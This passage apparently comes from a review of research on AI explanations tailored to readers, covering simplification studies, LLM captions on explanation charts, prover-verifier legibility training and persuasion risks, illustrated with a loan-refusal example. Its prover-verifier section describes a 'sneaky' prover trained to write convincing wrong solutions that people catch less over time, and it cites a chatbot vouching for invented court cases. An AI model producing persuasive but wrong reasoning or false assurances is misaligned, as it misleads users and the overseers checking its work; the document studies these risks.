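Answers nearly always got longer at every step. DeepSeek's did so for 99% of the questions. The share of unfamiliar words rose less consistently, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased it at all four steps for only 46% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the number of facts at all four steps for 33% of questions.

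Five versions in random order would pass this test less than 1% of the time, so the models clearly have some control over difficulty. They had least control at the top of the range, where Claude's version for a senior researcher had a larger share of unfamiliar words than its version for a postdoctoral researcher only 55% of the time. That is understandable because those two readers hardly differ, but the researchers got similar results when they widened the range to run from a child to an expert.

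They also let 16 people, mostly from scientific backgrounds, set the difficulty of a chatbot's answers with a slider. Thirteen liked having that control, and ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. A slider avoids the errors a system can make in estimating what a reader knows, but it relies on readers to notice when a version is wrong for them.

All these models came out in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The newest may well be better at tailoring explanations, but it would take a study with readers to show it.

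### Do readers understand more?

The best evidence that rewriting helps comes from text unrelated to AI advice. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) reports a randomised study of 4,563 people who read either original passages or versions simplified by a system built on Google's Gemini models. The developers had refined the system over 824 rounds to preserve as much meaning as possible. Readers of the simplified text answered 48.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the original. The gain is real but small, and more than half the answers were still wrong.

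Simplifying an explanation may not help readers who already know the subject. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), people read machine-written science summaries at three levels of complexity. Only readers at the bottom two points of a five-point scale of familiarity with the topic gave the simplest version significantly better ratings for understanding than the most complex one.

A simplification can also lose meaning in ways that readers do not object to. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from scientific and technical fields compared original summaries with rewritten ones, and preferred the rewritten version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. One reader complained that some new phrases, such as "chosen limit" for "arbitrary threshold", sounded awkward. "Chosen limit" also loses the warning that nobody had a good reason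 for that particular number, and suggests that somebody did.

In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), fifty people without medical training each read three plain-language summaries of medical evidence written by experts. For three other topics, they first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. They scored higher on comprehension questions about the personalised summaries than about the expert-written ones.

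The conversation itself may explain much of the improvement, because it gave people extra time and a chance to ask about whatever confused them. Practice could also have contributed, since everyone read the expert summaries first. But practice is a less likely explanation because scores jumped when people switched to the personalised summaries, rather than climbing steadily. The study still cannot show that the tailored text was better than an ordinary summary would have been after the same conversation.

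In a separate comparison of five language models, Chan and colleagues found that personalising summaries, for example by giving the model a profile of the reader, could increase the risk of invented claims and of text that reinforced the reader's biases. Suppose the bank's user model records that Nora blames her refusal on an old late payment. A letter tailored to that profile might open with her payment history, even though that was not the main reason for the refusal.

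### Text added to explanation charts

The experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* is the most direct test of the pipeline, because its 128 participants saw real explanation charts with and without a language model's text. The charts came from methods such as SHAP and LIME and covered seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. GPT-5.6 Sol received each chart as an image, along with information about the model being explained and the task. Its text described the system's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then added an analogy and a practical implication.

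The text raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. On the five-point scale, perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, by 0.19 points for a system that predicts people's jobs to 0.53 for the circuit boards. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more. An earlier run with 63 people and the older GPT-4o gave similar results, so the effect does not seem to depend on one model.

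The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the charts better, could spot a wrong prediction, or made better decisions, and they recommend that future studies measure all three. They also did not compare the language model's text with a caption written by a person, so any competent paragraph might have had the same effect.

Some of the text was also closer to advertising than explanation. The researchers had instructed the model to present the charts as decision support and to mention improvements in accuracy where possible. The circuit board text therefore ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study. That result is a good reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it is not evidence of whether this board is faulty. People who saw only the chart were not told about it.

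Almost all of the rise in trust went together with a rise in perceived understanding. The researchers acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may have given them an illusion of understanding that made the system seem more credible. One hint of an illusion is that people spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of them probably skimmed the text or looked less at the chart.

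### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers can train a model to produce reasoning that people can check, a property OpenAI calls legibility, instead of rewriting its explanations afterwards. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary training can greatly reduce legibility. They trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Human checkers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The checkers made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model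 outputs* (2024).

The remedy is a game between two language models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for *wrong* solutions that do so. Let V be how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem. The reward is

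c × h × V if V is positive, and −1 otherwise,

where c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A wrong solution with V = 2 therefore earns the sneaky prover 2 points and costs the helpful prover 2. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on the solutions that fooled it, so old tricks stop working.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, which is easy to catch. In a later round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so the checker has to reread the question to find the mistake.

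By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had kept about half of the accuracy gain from rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow, while one 10,000 times smaller, measured by training computation, made training unstable. The verifier thus stands in for the reader, and a single verifier cannot represent both a beginner and an expert.

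Legibility in this sense lets a reader check that an answer is correct, whatever process produced it, so it differs from faithfulness. This is close to what Fok and Weld ask of explanations. It suits mathematics, where the training problems have known answers, but a bank has no known answer for Nora's case.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy stayed at 57%, while a single model trained to do both jobs reached 22%. The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness, but the translator was free to invent a different route to that answer. For Nora, the equivalent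 would be a letter that correctly reports the refusal but gives any reasons that sound convincing. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

More accurate reasoning models tend to produce reasoning traces that are less helpful to weaker models, though there are exceptions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models and gave the opening part of each to a much weaker model to see whether it could finish the problem. Accuracy and helpfulness were negatively correlated (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. However, Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so the researchers overstate the pattern when they say that the best performers rank lowest.

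The results also suggest that shorter explanations are not necessarily clearer. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens (pieces of words), and ranked seventh for helpfulness. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second with an average of 5,716. However, boredom doesn't affect a weak model as it can a person, and a loan officer given eight times as much to read might do worse.

### Persuasion without information

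In the prover-verifier experiment, the training that produced clearer correct solutions also produced a model whose wrong solutions became harder for people to catch over successive rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this human test had design flaws. If a bank trained its letter-writing model on customers' ratings, it would reward the model for convincing people, even of something false.

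Readers' ratings do not reliably show how well they understood an explanation. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which readers rated model-written and human-written medical summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better. In their exam experiment, Palod and colleagues found a similar gap between how helpful explanations seemed and how well people judged the answers.

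None of these studies tested tailoring directly by giving people wrong advice with either a tailored or a standard explanation and comparing how many accepted it. A tailored explanation would probably be more persuasive, since it uses familiar words and can build on what the reader already believes, but the size of the effect is unknown.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model's account of its own output should not count as an explanation, because the model has no record of the calculation that produced the output. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

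The argument applies only partly to Nora's letter, where the language model describes another system whose behaviour SHAP has measured. The SHAP calculation supports the statement "credit used lowered your score the most", but not "your high credit use suggests financial strain". A bank could separate these two kinds of statement by having ordinary code insert the numbers and the statements that follow directly from them, and by labelling everything else as background.

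Sarkar proposes that a system asked to explain itself should first say that it cannot, then give arguments for and against its answer to help the user evaluate it. Giving arguments on both sides has some support, because two-sided explanations limited false trust the most in the exam experiment, though only by a small margin. Sarkar did not test the disclaimer, and readers may soon learn to skip it, as they do with other standard warnings.

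Automatic fact-checking, which Chan and colleagues used to look for invented claims, can find a sentence that the source does not support. It is much less likely to catch an accurate letter that omits the one fact Nora needs. To check for both problems, the bank could give a draft letter to another language model, without the table, and have it answer the questions used to test people. The letter has left something out if the model cannot identify which input mattered most, and it has added something the table does not show if the model answers confidently that a sixth loan would raise Nora's score.

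Simulated readers are unreliable, so the bank would still need to test real ones. It could give loan officers the applicant's file and a letter, which for some officers would be based on a correct table and for others on a table with two contributions swapped. If the officers trust both kinds of letter equally, they are being persuaded by the wording rather than the reasons.
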